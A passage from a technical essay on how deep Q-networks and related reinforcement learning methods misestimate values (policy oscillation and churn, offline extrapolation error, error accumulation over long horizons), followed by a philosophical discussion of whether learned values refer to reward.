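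Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, PC-PG, keeps a collection of past policies to start from, adds a bonus for unfamiliar states, and estimates values from the returns that policies actually collect. They prove that it earns at least 0.5 in this task, up to a small error, with a number of samples polynomial in the tree's depth. It may still miss a better policy inside the tree. They say that a similar guarantee for bootstrapping methods looks hard to obtain, but they do not prove that these methods must fail. They also use "delusional bias" more broadly than Lu and colleagues, since the wrong value in the tree could come from any approximation error.

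Not every method that learns a policy has this advantage, either. Young and Sutton note that when an agent estimates the gradient from complete returns, the best policy it can represent is always a fixed point, although the agent may get stuck at a worse one. Many practical methods replace those returns with a learned value network to reduce noise. In Young and Sutton's experiments on the hardest task, agents that did this converged to the worse path, as Q-learning did.

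## When the agent's own behaviour supplies the data

A deep Q-network collects its own training data. It uses its values to choose actions, its actions determine which transitions enter the replay buffer, and those transitions determine which values training corrects. Most of the examples so far avoided this feedback loop by fixing the data in advance. With the loop, the values may never settle, because every change of policy changes the data they have to fit. They may also settle while some are still wrong, because the agent doesn't take the actions that would expose the errors.

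### Oscillation between policies

Sarsa is a close relative of Q-learning. Its target uses the value of the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next, instead of the maximum:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

The values describe the policy the agent is following, including its random moves, and fresh data always match that policy. This removes the off-policy part of the deadly triad. But Gordon found in 1996 that a Sarsa agent with shared weights can still switch between policies forever.

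Young and Sutton reproduce the effect in a task small enough to work through by hand. The agent's only choice is in state A, where it goes left through B and D or right through C and E. The left path gives rewards of −1 and then 1, and the right path gives −1 and then 3, so without discounting, going left is worth 0 and right is worth 2. The agent keeps one shared value for B and E and another for C and D.

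| State | True value | Estimate if the agent always goes left | Estimate if it always goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (left path) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D (left path) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C (right path) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E (right path) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An agent that always goes left learns the exact values of B and D. At A it then compares 0 for B with 1 for C, so it switches to going right. It then learns the exact values of C and E, compares 3 for B with 2 for C, and switches back. If it goes right in a fraction $\rho$ of episodes, the estimates are $3\rho$ for B and $1+\rho$ for C, so the path it takes more often has the lower estimate.

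Bootstrapping doesn't cause this, since the estimates in the table are averages of complete returns. The agent's values are exact for every state it visits, and the problem comes from comparing a state it visits with one it doesn't. Young and Sutton also ran actor-critic agents, which change their policy gradually. These agents stopped oscillating and settled on a random mixture of the two paths. For an agent that learns from complete returns, the formulas give a balance point at $\rho = 0.5$, where the agent estimates both paths at 1.5 but earns 1 on average.

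Swapping the two rewards on the left path, so that 1 comes before −1, gives a worse result. The true value of D becomes −1, and B looks better than C whichever path the agent has been taking. This is the hardest task mentioned earlier, on which Young and Sutton's agents converged to the worse path even though the agent can represent the better policy and the exact values of every state it visits.

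Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proved that the weights of Sarsa with linear features may oscillate but cannot diverge, provided that the agent changes its policy only between episodes. Each policy pulls the weights toward its own fixed point. Because there are finitely many greedy policies, these fixed points all lie within a bounded region, and the weights eventually enter a bounded region and stay there. Gordon concedes that the bound is too loose to suggest that the values are useful. Zhang, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, in *On the Chattering of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a rate of convergence to a bounded region for a variant that confines the weights to a ball. They show that this region is much smaller than the ball if rewards are not too large. For Q-learning, the 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues likewise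 bounds the weights without showing that they settle.

### Policy churn

These oscillations depend on a shortage of capacity, and they disappeared in Young and Sutton's tests when the network had two more hidden units. Large networks show a different kind of instability. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues compared each Atari network with a copy from one update earlier, using states from the replay buffer. For Double DQN, a single update on a batch of 32 transitions changed the greedy action in about 9% of states. The figure was about 6% for R2D2, a much larger agent with a recurrent network.

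At a rate of 10% per update, the average state changes its greedy action a million times over 10 million updates. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in a tenth of all states. The median guess was 1,000. Churn continued at about 5% per update late in training, even on Pong, where play was arguably already optimal.

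Schaul and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time, starting from partly trained agents:

- Fixing the data distribution left churn high.
- Replacing the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns also left it high.
- Freezing every layer except the last, so that the agent became linear, cut it dramatically.

Schaul et al. (2022) conclude that policy churn comes from noisy updates to a deep network in which each update can affect every state. They doubt that it is the kind of policy oscillation Gordon described, because networks with more capacity churned more.

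Churn makes it harder to interpret a learned value as an estimate of the return from the agent's own greedy policy. Double DQN makes one update every four actions. With a discount of 0.99, most of the discount weight in a value falls on roughly the next 100 actions. During those actions, the network receives 25 updates, and the greedy action in an average state changes two or three times. The agent therefore never follows one greedy policy long enough during training to collect that policy's return. The difference in return may be small when the competing actions are worth nearly the same, as is common in Atari games.

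*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a feedback loop in which an update shifts the values of states outside the batch, the shifted values change the policy, and the changed policy affects later updates.

Churn also helps the agent explore, because its greedy action keeps changing. Double DQN usually played well on Atari with random exploration switched off after the first 2% of training. Choosing actions with the target network, which changes only every 120,000 frames, removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour and sometimes lowered its scores. With both changes, performance collapsed in most games.

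### Corrective feedback

An agent needs to try different actions to find out which of its values are wrong. Suppose a state offers two actions that end the episode, with rewards of 1 and 2, and the agent's initial values for them are 3 and 0. A greedy agent tries the first action, and its value falls to 1. This is still above 0, so the agent never tries the action worth 2. A greedy agent corrects overestimates by acting on them, but it needs exploration to correct underestimates.

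Kumar, Gupta and Levine (*DisCor*, 2020) call this correction of overvalued actions "corrective feedback" and show that bootstrapping can prevent it. In the one-step example, the target is the real reward. In a longer task, the target depends on the estimated value of the next state. If that estimate is wrong, repeating the action only fits the current value more closely to a wrong target.

A tree with seven states illustrates the problem. Each episode starts at the root, goes left or right twice, and ends with a reward at one of four leaves. The root appears in every episode, but under a coin-flip policy each leaf appears in only a quarter of them. Only the leaves have targets made of real reward, so the agent trains most often where its targets are least reliable. Shared weights make this worse, because frequent updates near the root also disturb the values at the leaves.

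Kumar and colleagues prove that in a family of such trees with $2^H$ states, on-policy or replayed Q-learning needs on the order of $\gamma^{-H}$ rounds of backup and regression to reach $Q^*$, if it gets there at all, even though the features can represent $Q^*$ almost perfectly. The bound weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For $H = 20$ it is about a million at $\gamma = 0.5$ but only 1.2 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so it doesn't explain slow learning at the discounts used on Atari.

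In the experiments, the researchers gave a small neural network every transition in several simple tasks, so poor exploration could not explain the results, and varied only the weight of each transition in training. With on-policy weights, the error relative to $Q^*$ fell quickly and then levelled off well above zero. With replay-buffer weights, it sometimes rose sharply even when the policy was close to optimal. For long periods, the error grew most in the states the policy visited most. When they trained a network on true values instead, the error fell in the states the policy visited.

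The DisCor algorithm trains a second network, $\Delta$, to estimate how much error has accumulated in each value. It then gives each transition a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma\,\Delta(s',a')}{\tau}\right)$$

where $a'$ is the greedy action in the next state and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights fall. Training therefore concentrates on transitions whose targets are probably accurate. Prioritised replay instead favours large TD errors, and it did poorly on the same robot tasks. On a benchmark of ten robotic manipulation tasks learned together, soft actor-critic with DisCor made progress on seven after 500,000 steps, against three without it.

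The estimate $\Delta$ is itself bootstrapped, since its target is the size of the current TD error plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next state and action. Values that are wrong but consistent with each other produce no TD error, so DisCor cannot detect them.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that trains on a fixed dataset gets no corrective feedback. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values such an agent can give to actions missing from the data. These values can enter the target whenever the policy selects a missing action in the next state.

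Tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset provably converges to the optimal values of an altered task. In that task, outcomes occur as often as they do in the data, and every untried action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value estimate. For those actions, the bottom card in Watkins and Dayan's card game, which holds the initial estimate, never drops out.

Suppose that in the three-cell corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, the data contain every move except stepping left from cell 2, whose initial value is 3. Replay then sets the values of stepping right from cell 1 and left from cell 3 to 2.7. The greedy agent walks back and forth between cells 1 and 2 and earns nothing, although every recorded reward is correct. If the agent could add to its data, a single step left from cell 2 would supply the missing transition, and replay would bring all six values to $Q^*$.

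Fujimoto and colleagues tested deep networks on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The learner was DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous movements, and it never acted during training. They used three datasets of a million steps each:

| Dataset | What happened to the learner |
|---|---|
| Everything another DDPG agent experienced while training, with large random disturbances | Unstable values, and worse performance than the agent that gathered the data |
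| The experience of a second DDPG agent, shared as that agent trained | Worse performance than the second agent in every trial |
| The behaviour of a trained expert | Quickly adopted actions the expert never took, and the values diverged |

Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, takes the maximum in the target only over actions that resemble those in the data. In the corridor, this removes the guess of 3 from every target, and the remaining values are correct. On four kinds of dataset, including noisy demonstrations, the method matched or beat the policy that gathered the data. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), reports the same weakness in existing methods on Atari. When trained on data from a single policy, they did worse than both that policy and an ordinary DQN that gathered its own data.

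### The tandem experiment

These failures all involve missing actions, bootstrapping and shared weights. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these factors by extending the shared-experience design. They trained two Double DQN networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights on identical batches in the same order. Only one, the active network, chose actions in the game.

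The passive network generally played far worse than the active one across 57 Atari games. After 100 million steps, the two networks' greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. Their values were similar for the actions the active agent usually took and less closely related for the others. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

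| Change to the passive network's training | Effect |
|---|---|
| Use targets computed by the active network | Overestimation relative to the active network disappeared, but play improved only a little |
| Make more updates on the same data | Play got worse |
| Take 10–20% of the training data from its own play | The gap shrank substantially |
| Take half of the data from its own play | The gap disappeared |
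| Share all layers except the last with the active network | Play matched the active network's |

The first row shows that bootstrapping amplified the errors in the values but did not cause most of the failure in play. In a second, more severe test, the researchers copied a trained network, froze the original, and trained only the copy on data the original continued to generate. The copy started out playing well and learned from data generated by the same policy it started with, but its play collapsed in all but the easiest games.

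The passive copy still collapsed when Sarsa replaced Q-learning, and again when the copy was trained by plain regression onto Monte Carlo returns. In the Monte Carlo case, its error against the observed returns stayed small while its play deteriorated. It had learned accurate values for the actions in its data and unreliable values for the rest, and one overvalued action in a state is enough to mislead a greedy agent. Schaul and colleagues measured enough churn to make such mistakes likely, since every update changes many greedy actions and a passive network never tests the new ones.

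Even Monte Carlo targets, which consist entirely of observed reward, cannot by themselves keep a network's values tied to reward. The agent must also take the actions it values most highly, often enough for their outcomes to enter its training data. Ostrovski and colleagues go further and conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. Their evidence comes mainly from Double DQN on a handful of games, and methods designed for fixed data do considerably better.

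### Pessimism in place of correction

If an agent cannot test an attractive action, it can lower the action's value in advance. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual loss for each recorded state $s$ and action $a$:

$$\alpha\left(\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a') \;-\; Q(s,a)\right)$$

The first term is close to the highest action value in the state, so the penalty lowers the values of whichever actions currently look best and raises the value of the recorded one. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting estimate of the policy's value is no higher than its true value.

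This was checked on Hopper by subtracting the policy's actual discounted return from its predicted value. BEAR, one of the methods compared, keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The last two columns show results using the lowest estimate from several networks, a common way to reduce overestimation.

| Source of the data | Conservative Q-learning | BEAR | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks |
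|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre policy | −7 | 4 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |
| Mixture of policies | −11 | 1,399 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Mediocre and expert policies | −43 | 66 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |

The penalty also improved play. With 1% of the data from a DQN's training run, conservative Q-learning scored 14,012 on the Atari game Q\*bert, while the best earlier method scored 384. With 10% of the data, its advantage was smaller, and an earlier method outscored it on two of the five games.

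Kumar and colleagues show that, when the values are stored in a table, their method maximises the return in a task reconstructed from the data, minus a penalty for departing from the policy that collected it. The values are therefore not ordinary estimates of return. The value of an action that never appears in the data can only fall, however good the action is. The method thus replaces overvaluation with undervaluation, and a fixed dataset cannot correct either error.

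Researchers are still trying to reduce that pessimism. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine conservative values with multi-step targets. Their method clearly outperformed one-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data. The fixed point of the multi-step backup lies closer to the values of the policy that gathered the data. The extra reward in the targets therefore comes from that policy, and it makes the agent's values more accurate only to the extent that the agent behaves like that policy.

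## Errors that build up over long horizons

One-step targets propagate reward back one step at a time, so the estimated value of a state many steps before a reward depends on a chain of later estimates. In a robot task with one reward after 1,000 steps, the chain has about 1,000 links. If each link adds a small error, the first state's estimated value can be badly wrong even when training doesn't diverge and the data cover every state.

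### Adding up the errors

On a fixed path, let $e_t$ be the Bellman error at step $t$ and $\epsilon_t$ the value error, both positive when the estimate is too high. Applying Fujimoto and colleagues' relation between the two at every step gives

$$\epsilon_t = e_t + \gamma\,\epsilon_{t+1} = e_t + \gamma e_{t+1} + \gamma^2 e_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value error is the discounted sum of all later Bellman errors. If each equals $\delta$, the sum approaches $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ on a long path, which is the worst case for errors no larger than $\delta$. Random errors partly cancel. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that without discounting, the accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of steps if the individual errors average zero and are weakly correlated.

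| Error in each target | Value error, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Value error, $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always $\delta$, one-step targets | $100\,\delta$ | $1{,}000\,\delta$ |
| Independent and random, typical size $\delta$, one-step targets | $7\,\delta$ | $22\,\delta$ |
| Always $\delta$, 50-step targets | $2.5\,\delta$ | $20\,\delta$ |

How much this matters depends on where the reward is. In a task that gives 1 point per step, the true value also grows from 100 to 1,000, so a constant error of 0.1 per step makes the value 10% too high at either discount. If the only reward is 1 point at the end of a path, the true value doesn't grow in this way, because it can never exceed 1.

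Suppose a path to such a goal takes 500 steps, $\gamma = 0.999$, and every target except the last is 0.001 too high. The state next to the goal has value 1. The state before it gets an estimate of $0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 = 1$, and so does every earlier state, although the first state's true value is 0.61. Because the estimates are the same all along the path, the agent can't tell from them whether it is approaching the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same errors leave the estimates rising toward the goal, but the first state's estimate is 0.106 when its true value is 0.0066.

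### TD and Monte Carlo targets in deep networks

Monte Carlo targets have no chain of estimates. In *TD or not TD* (2018), Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested whether the old preference for TD learning still held for deep networks. They trained agents on fresh experience in first-person 3D mazes and varied the number of observed rewards in the target. Twenty rewards worked best in all three tasks. They attributed the worse results with more rewards to variance, since noisy targets obscure the small differences between values that determine which action to choose.

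A Monte Carlo agent, trained without any bootstrapping, predicted the undiscounted sum of rewards over the next 32 steps and ignored everything later. It kept up with 20-step Q-learning even in the sparsest version of a task about collecting health kits, where a human player needed 44 steps on average to get from one kit to the next, longer than the agent's horizon. When the reward for each kit arrived two steps late, scores fell by 8–12% for both of these agents and by 30–40% for agents with five-step targets.

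When the only reward came at the end of the episode, the Monte Carlo agent finished with an average health of 43, compared with 76 for 20-step Q-learning. It also scored lower than 20-step Q-learning on four of five Atari games. In simple grid worlds, where the agent has little to learn about perception, five-step targets worked best.

Another experiment suggests that vision matters because Monte Carlo targets train the visual layers better. Amiranashvili and colleagues trained networks with each kind of target, froze the layers that process the image, and retrained the last two layers on a combat task using 20-step Q-learning. The agent scored 31.8 with visual layers from Monte Carlo training and 18.0 with those from 20-step Q-learning. This fits a suggestion in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* that agents could use Monte Carlo targets while the network still confuses different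 states and switch to TD later.

These results concern rewards at most a few dozen steps away, and the Monte Carlo agent's values were closely tied to observed reward only because they left out all reward beyond 32 steps.

### A thousand times more data

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would let agents trained on fixed datasets solve much longer tasks. The four simulated robot tasks were rearranging eight cubes, solving "Lights Out" puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. Each agent had to reach a given goal, with no intermediate reward. Scripted policies pursuing random goals generated the datasets, which ranged from 1 million to 1 billion steps. To make long-term decision-making the main difficulty, the researchers gave the agents exact state information instead of images and removed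 goals that the data might not support.

None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks, and all four scored zero on the cubes at every dataset size. One of the methods was soft actor-critic with a penalty for departing from recorded actions. On the 20-button puzzle, its success rate stayed below 20% however much data it had:

| Recorded steps | One-step targets | 25-step targets | SHARSA |
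|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 19% | 40% | 95% |
| 100 million | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 96% |

The agents in the first two columns had the same network and discount, 0.999. SHARSA, the researchers' own method, also shortens the sequence of decisions. It values the recorded behaviour 25 steps at a time, picks the most valuable of several sampled subgoals, and imitates the recorded actions to reach it. In the maze, with 100 million steps, 50-step targets raised the success rate from 36% to 91%.

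Park and colleagues tried many other fixes for the one-step agent, including networks of up to 591 million weights, Transformers, ten value networks instead of two, slower target network updates and five times as much training. Several helped in the maze, but none worked across the tasks. An early trial of the classification loss HL-Gauss brought no significant gain, and minimising the Bellman error directly failed almost completely.

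Success rates don't show whether value errors caused the failures, so the researchers also built a "combination lock" whose true values they knew. It is a line of states, and in each one the correct action moves the agent forward while the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the end. They trained deep Q-networks with one-step and 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The two networks had similar TD errors, but the one-step network had much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the end. Its success rate also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates made little difference.

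Park's essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) concludes that one-step errors accumulate too severely for more data and larger models to fix, and suggests that this is why practitioners almost never use discounts above 0.999. It acknowledges that multi-step returns help only by a constant factor. For example, a 4,000-step task with 50-step targets still has a chain of 80 estimates.

### Whether the real obstacle is coverage

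Long tasks may instead be hard because they have more states. In a reply to the essay, a commenter called lalaland1125 argued that the number of possible states usually grows exponentially with the horizon, so Q-learning needs exponentially more data. On-policy learning avoids much of this problem because it samples only states near its current policy. The essay's anecdotal evidence is that successes such as OpenAI Five and the training of language models used on-policy methods. This fits either explanation, because those methods rely less on one-step bootstrapping and the states they sample are more relevant.

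The combination lock separates the effect of a long horizon from the effect of missing data. The number of states grows only in proportion to the lock's length, and the one-step network trained on data that covered every state and action evenly, but its values still got worse as the lock got longer. Missing data also can't fully explain why the one-step agent succeeded on the puzzles 16% of the time and the 25-step agent 71%, because both learned from the same billion steps.

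Park and colleagues also showed that standard methods do well on smaller versions of the tasks with data from the same scripts. This is weaker evidence against the coverage explanation, because a smaller puzzle differs in coverage as well as in length. A 16-button puzzle has about 65,000 light patterns, and a 20-button puzzle has about a million.

Accumulated bootstrapping error does not explain every failure. On the cubes, one-step and 50-step targets both scored zero, while a two-level imitation method that learned no values reached 27%. The harder problem there seems to be working out which action leads toward a distant goal. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which estimates values from the states that followed in recorded episodes and does not bootstrap, reached 76% in the maze with 100 million steps but only 19% on the 20-button puzzle with a billion steps.

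### What longer returns bring with them

Longer returns shorten the chain but import the mistakes of the policy that collected the data. Xu and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula for a path of $H$ steps without discounting or randomness:

$$(\text{value error at the start})^2 \;\approx\; \frac{H}{n}\,L \;+\; \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2$$

$L$ is the mean squared TD error of the $n$-step targets, and $\bar{A}$ is the average value lost by taking a recorded action instead of the one the evaluated policy would choose. The first term covers errors that accumulate along the chain, and the second covers poor actions in the data.

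Over 1,000 steps with a typical TD error of 0.1, one-step targets give a value error of about 3.2. If each recorded action loses 0.001 of value on average, 50-step targets reduce the error to 1.1. If each loses 0.01, they raise it to 9.8. The data for the 64-step network on Park and colleagues' lock avoided this problem because the actions in each segment were either all correct or all wrong. When Xu and colleagues built a similar lock and corrupted some of the data, multi-step targets failed.

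The formula leaves out the effect of randomness, which makes targets built from long returns high-variance and unreliable. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) treats this as a problem in its own right.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) uses long returns without fully trusting them, by treating them as a constraint. On average, an optimal value can't be lower than the rewards the agent then collected over $n$ steps plus the discounted optimal value of the state it reached, so the method penalises estimates that break this inequality. In the giant maze it succeeded 75.7% of the time. One-step targets solved none of the five maze tasks, and ordinary multi-step targets improved only up to four steps and then got worse. Park and colleagues succeeded with 50 steps in the same maze, so the best length depends on the data and the algorithm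 as well as the task. In random environments the penalty introduces some bias, because the inequality holds only on average.

Xu and colleagues' method extends the return through each recorded action only if the network values that action at least as highly as the best of several actions sampled from a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour. Otherwise it bootstraps at that point. On long robot tasks the method outperformed one-step targets, fixed multi-step targets and the inequality method, although most of its targets spanned only one or a few steps. The network's estimates therefore control how much observed reward enters its targets. If the network overrates a sampled action, the method cuts off a return that might have corrected other estimates.

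### Joining two halves of a path

Another approach computes the value of a long route from the values of two shorter ones. If an agent gets a reward of 1 on reaching a goal $d$ steps away, the optimal value is $\gamma^d$, so the value of a route through an intermediate state is the product of the values of its two parts. With $\gamma = 0.999$, two 500-step parts worth 0.61 each make a 1,000-step route worth 0.37. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) uses such products as training targets. In the ideal case, each round of updates doubles the distance covered, so 12 rounds are enough to cover 4,096 steps.

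They compared the method with TD and Monte Carlo learning on three of the long tasks, using a billion recorded steps for each:

| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| 24-button puzzle | 13% | 37% | 51% |

Transitive RL also matched the best multi-step TD agent on each task without anyone having to choose $n$.

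Having fewer rounds does not by itself reduce the worst-case error, because assembling a 4,096-step path from single steps still takes 4,095 multiplications. If each made the result 0.1% too high, the final value would be about 60 times the correct one, the same as after 4,095 one-step backups with that relative error. The gain has to come from smaller errors at each multiplication or from faster learning. Transitive RL gives shorter segments more weight in training, which should keep their values accurate for the longer segments that depend on them.

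The method also assumes that actions have predictable outcomes. Suppose an action reaches the goal one time in ten. In the episode where it works, the goal is one step away, so the rule gives the action the value for that distance. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this as valuing the luckiest trajectories. It adds a one-step TD target, which averages over outcomes, and reports the highest average success rate across 19 tasks.

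*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trains on short segments before the longer ones that depend on them and gets much more precise long-range values than Transitive RL. This procedure alone, however, recovers only the values of the policy that collected the data. Finding better routes requires combining parts of different episodes, so the method adds a separate multi-step update.

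## Are the learned values about reward?

Researchers describe a value that has drifted over a thousand backups as a bad estimate of reward. The description assumes that the value was an estimate of reward in the first place, and the way a deep Q-network learns gives some grounds for doubting that. A sceptic can put the doubt as an argument with four premises:

1. Training moves the network only toward targets that contain its own estimates.
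2. Those estimates make up most of each target.
3. When states share parameters, the values that training produces need not equal the return of any policy.
4. A quantity refers to whatever its training makes it match.

The sceptic concludes that the values refer to a self-consistent construct and not to reward. This is a stronger claim than saying the values are inaccurate, because an inaccurate value could still be about reward, just as a wrong weather forecast is still about the weather. If the sceptic is right, a value of 150 in an Atari game is not about the game's rewards, so it can't be a wrong forecast of them.

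### Targets made of estimates

Premise 1 is slightly too strong, because on the last step of an episode the target is the observed reward alone. In the three-cell corridor, this applies to two of the six state-action pairs, and the values of the other four all depend on those two. But in a task with very long episodes, the premise is close to true.

The main problem with premises 1 and 2 is that they also hold for an agent that stores its values in a table. Under Watkins and Dayan's conditions, that agent's values converge to the optimal returns. So values can be about reward alone even when their targets consist mostly of estimates.

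It matters where the estimates came from. When a shopkeeper adds each day's sales to a running total, the new total is almost entirely yesterday's number, but it is still a total of sales because yesterday's number was one too. For a linear agent that evaluates a fixed policy, each update is linear in the current weights and the rewards, so a value is always exactly the sum of a part due to the starting weights and a part due to observed rewards. In the one-state loop, the first part fades and the second approaches the true value.

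The sceptic can answer that a value's origin doesn't determine what it refers to. In the two-state chain with a reward of 1 at every step and a weight that starts at 0, the learned value comes entirely from observed rewards, yet it grows without limit and matches no return.

### Values that match no policy's return

Premise 3, that learned values need not match a return, is true. The Atari experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues support it, since 61% of their Q-learning runs produced values beyond the largest return the rules allow. The premise is still compatible with some networks having values that come close to a return.

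A different objection is that a value can differ from every real return and still be a sum of rewards. In the two-state example, one weight serves both A and B, and with 90% of the data from A it settles at 0.526. The true values are 0.9 and 1, but 0.526 is correct for a task in which A and B are a single state. Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* makes a related point about people, that how an agent divides its situation into states and actions determines which problem it is solving. When two friends play tic-tac-toe, one may attend to the board and the overall score while the other, a novice, also watches for the opponent's winces, so they face different problems in the same match. By this reasoning, an agent that can't tell A from B faces a one-state problem and has solved it correctly.

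The reply works for only some values. The merged task depends on the data as well as on the division into states, so the agent's task would change whenever its replay buffer changed. In Scherrer's example, every reward is 1 but the values are −7.5 and −15, which are not discounted sums of reward in any process.

### From matching to meaning

The argument depends most on premise 4, which turns a fact about training into a claim about reference. A simpler relative of this premise is the crude causal theory, on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains the standard objection. A cat usually causes Joan's belief that there is a cat, but one day a small fox causes it, and she is mistaken. On the crude theory, this isn't a mistake, because anything that causes the belief becomes part of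 its meaning. Her belief would therefore mean "a cat or a small fox".

Premise 4 has the same consequence. If 0.526 refers to whatever training made it match, then it is correct by definition, and so were DQN's predictions in the 49 games where van Hasselt and colleagues found them too high. But "too high" had a clear meaning because they compared the predictions with the returns, and Double DQN narrowed the gap and usually played better. The sceptic can reply that Double DQN merely has a different fixed point with a better greedy policy, but has to refer to returns to explain what makes that policy better.

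Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, discuss a theory of the brain in which internal models predict sensory input and error signals correct them. They distinguish how a representation gets its content from how it stays accurate, which weakens the premise further. If the same distinction applies to a Q-network, TD errors can pull a value toward its target without determining what the value is about. Their own account of content is harder to apply, because they hold that a model represents the world by resembling its structure, as a map does, and a Q-value is a single number.

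A sceptic might revise the premise to say that a value refers to what training would make it match under good conditions. For Q-learning, good conditions are a table and endless practice of every action. The values then match $Q^*$, which supports the opposite of the sceptic's conclusion. The sceptic therefore has to dispute which conditions count as good. With a table but only a fixed dataset, for example, the values converge to those of an altered task. Anyone who prefers one set of conditions needs a reason, and rival accounts of reference differ on what that reason is.

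### Correlation with actual returns

On the simplest account, a value is about the return if the two rise and fall together. The Seaquest network seems to meet this condition, since its value moved with the points it was about to score.

The philosopher Fred Dretske based a theory on a strict form of this relation, in which a state indicates a condition only if the condition certainly holds whenever the state occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a state can never be wrong, which is why Dretske later added functions to the theory. A looser, statistical correlation allows errors, but it ignores size, so values ten times too large can correlate perfectly with returns. It also doesn't single out what a value is about, since the Seaquest value correlated with enemies on the screen as well as with points.

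The correlation can also hold for some actions and not others. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive network, trained on Monte Carlo returns, accurately predicted the returns in its training data, but its play collapsed. By the correlation account, its outputs would be about reward when the action was in the data, but would not be about anything in particular for other actions.

### What the values are for

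Explaining what a value is about by its function, rather than by its causes, leaves room for error. On the most common view, an item's function is what earlier items of its type were selected for, so a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. If a value's function is to forecast reward, a bad forecast fails at that function but is still about reward.

Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, applies this kind of reasoning to the signals that dopamine neurons send when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. Shea argues that such a signal has two contents: that the stored estimate of an action's average reward differs from the current feedback by a certain amount, and an instruction to revise the estimate in proportion. On this view, the stored estimate is about reward.

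Shea uses a simplified model in which the reward follows the action immediately, so the feedback is the reward itself. In a deep Q-network the feedback contains another estimate, which makes the signal's content less clear. When the entry in the one-state loop is 500, the TD error is −4 because the entry exceeds its target by 4, but the entry exceeds the return by 400. Shea's account of the error signal fits DQN only if the signal is about the target rather than the return, which supports the sceptic's view.

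Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses DQN as a main example in arguing that learning from feedback produces functions much as natural selection does. On this account, if a feature of a system persists because of its effects, its function is to produce those effects. Butlin sets representation aside, so applying the account to what the values refer to is an extension. Each gradient step adjusts the weights to bring predictions closer to their targets. If that is what training selects for, the function of the weights is to match the targets, and the values again seem to refer to the sceptic's construct rather than to reward.

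Over many steps, however, Q-learning passes credit for a reward back through the actions that led to it, as Butlin describes, so the agent comes to choose actions because they contribute to later reward. Butlin also notes that learning procedures have functions of their own, which come from natural selection or design. Engineers use Q-learning because its greedy policies collect reward, and Mnih and colleagues built their network to approximate $Q^*$. This is a reason to treat a table with complete data as the good conditions, since the procedure then does what its designers chose it for.

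A drawback of this view is that a value's reference depends on the network's history as well as its weights. Butlin accepts a similar consequence for agency, holding that a system trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's behaviour exactly is not an agent, although the original is. By the same reasoning, a network trained to copy DQN's outputs could compute identical numbers whose function was to match DQN rather than to forecast reward.

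Functional accounts also disagree about what the function is. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, hold that representations in reinforcement learning succeed by maximising reward, not by being true. Some Atari agents had values around 1,000, ten times any possible return, and still played reasonably well. Those values largely succeeded by Rusanen and colleagues' standard, though they failed completely as forecasts.

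### The solution of the training equation

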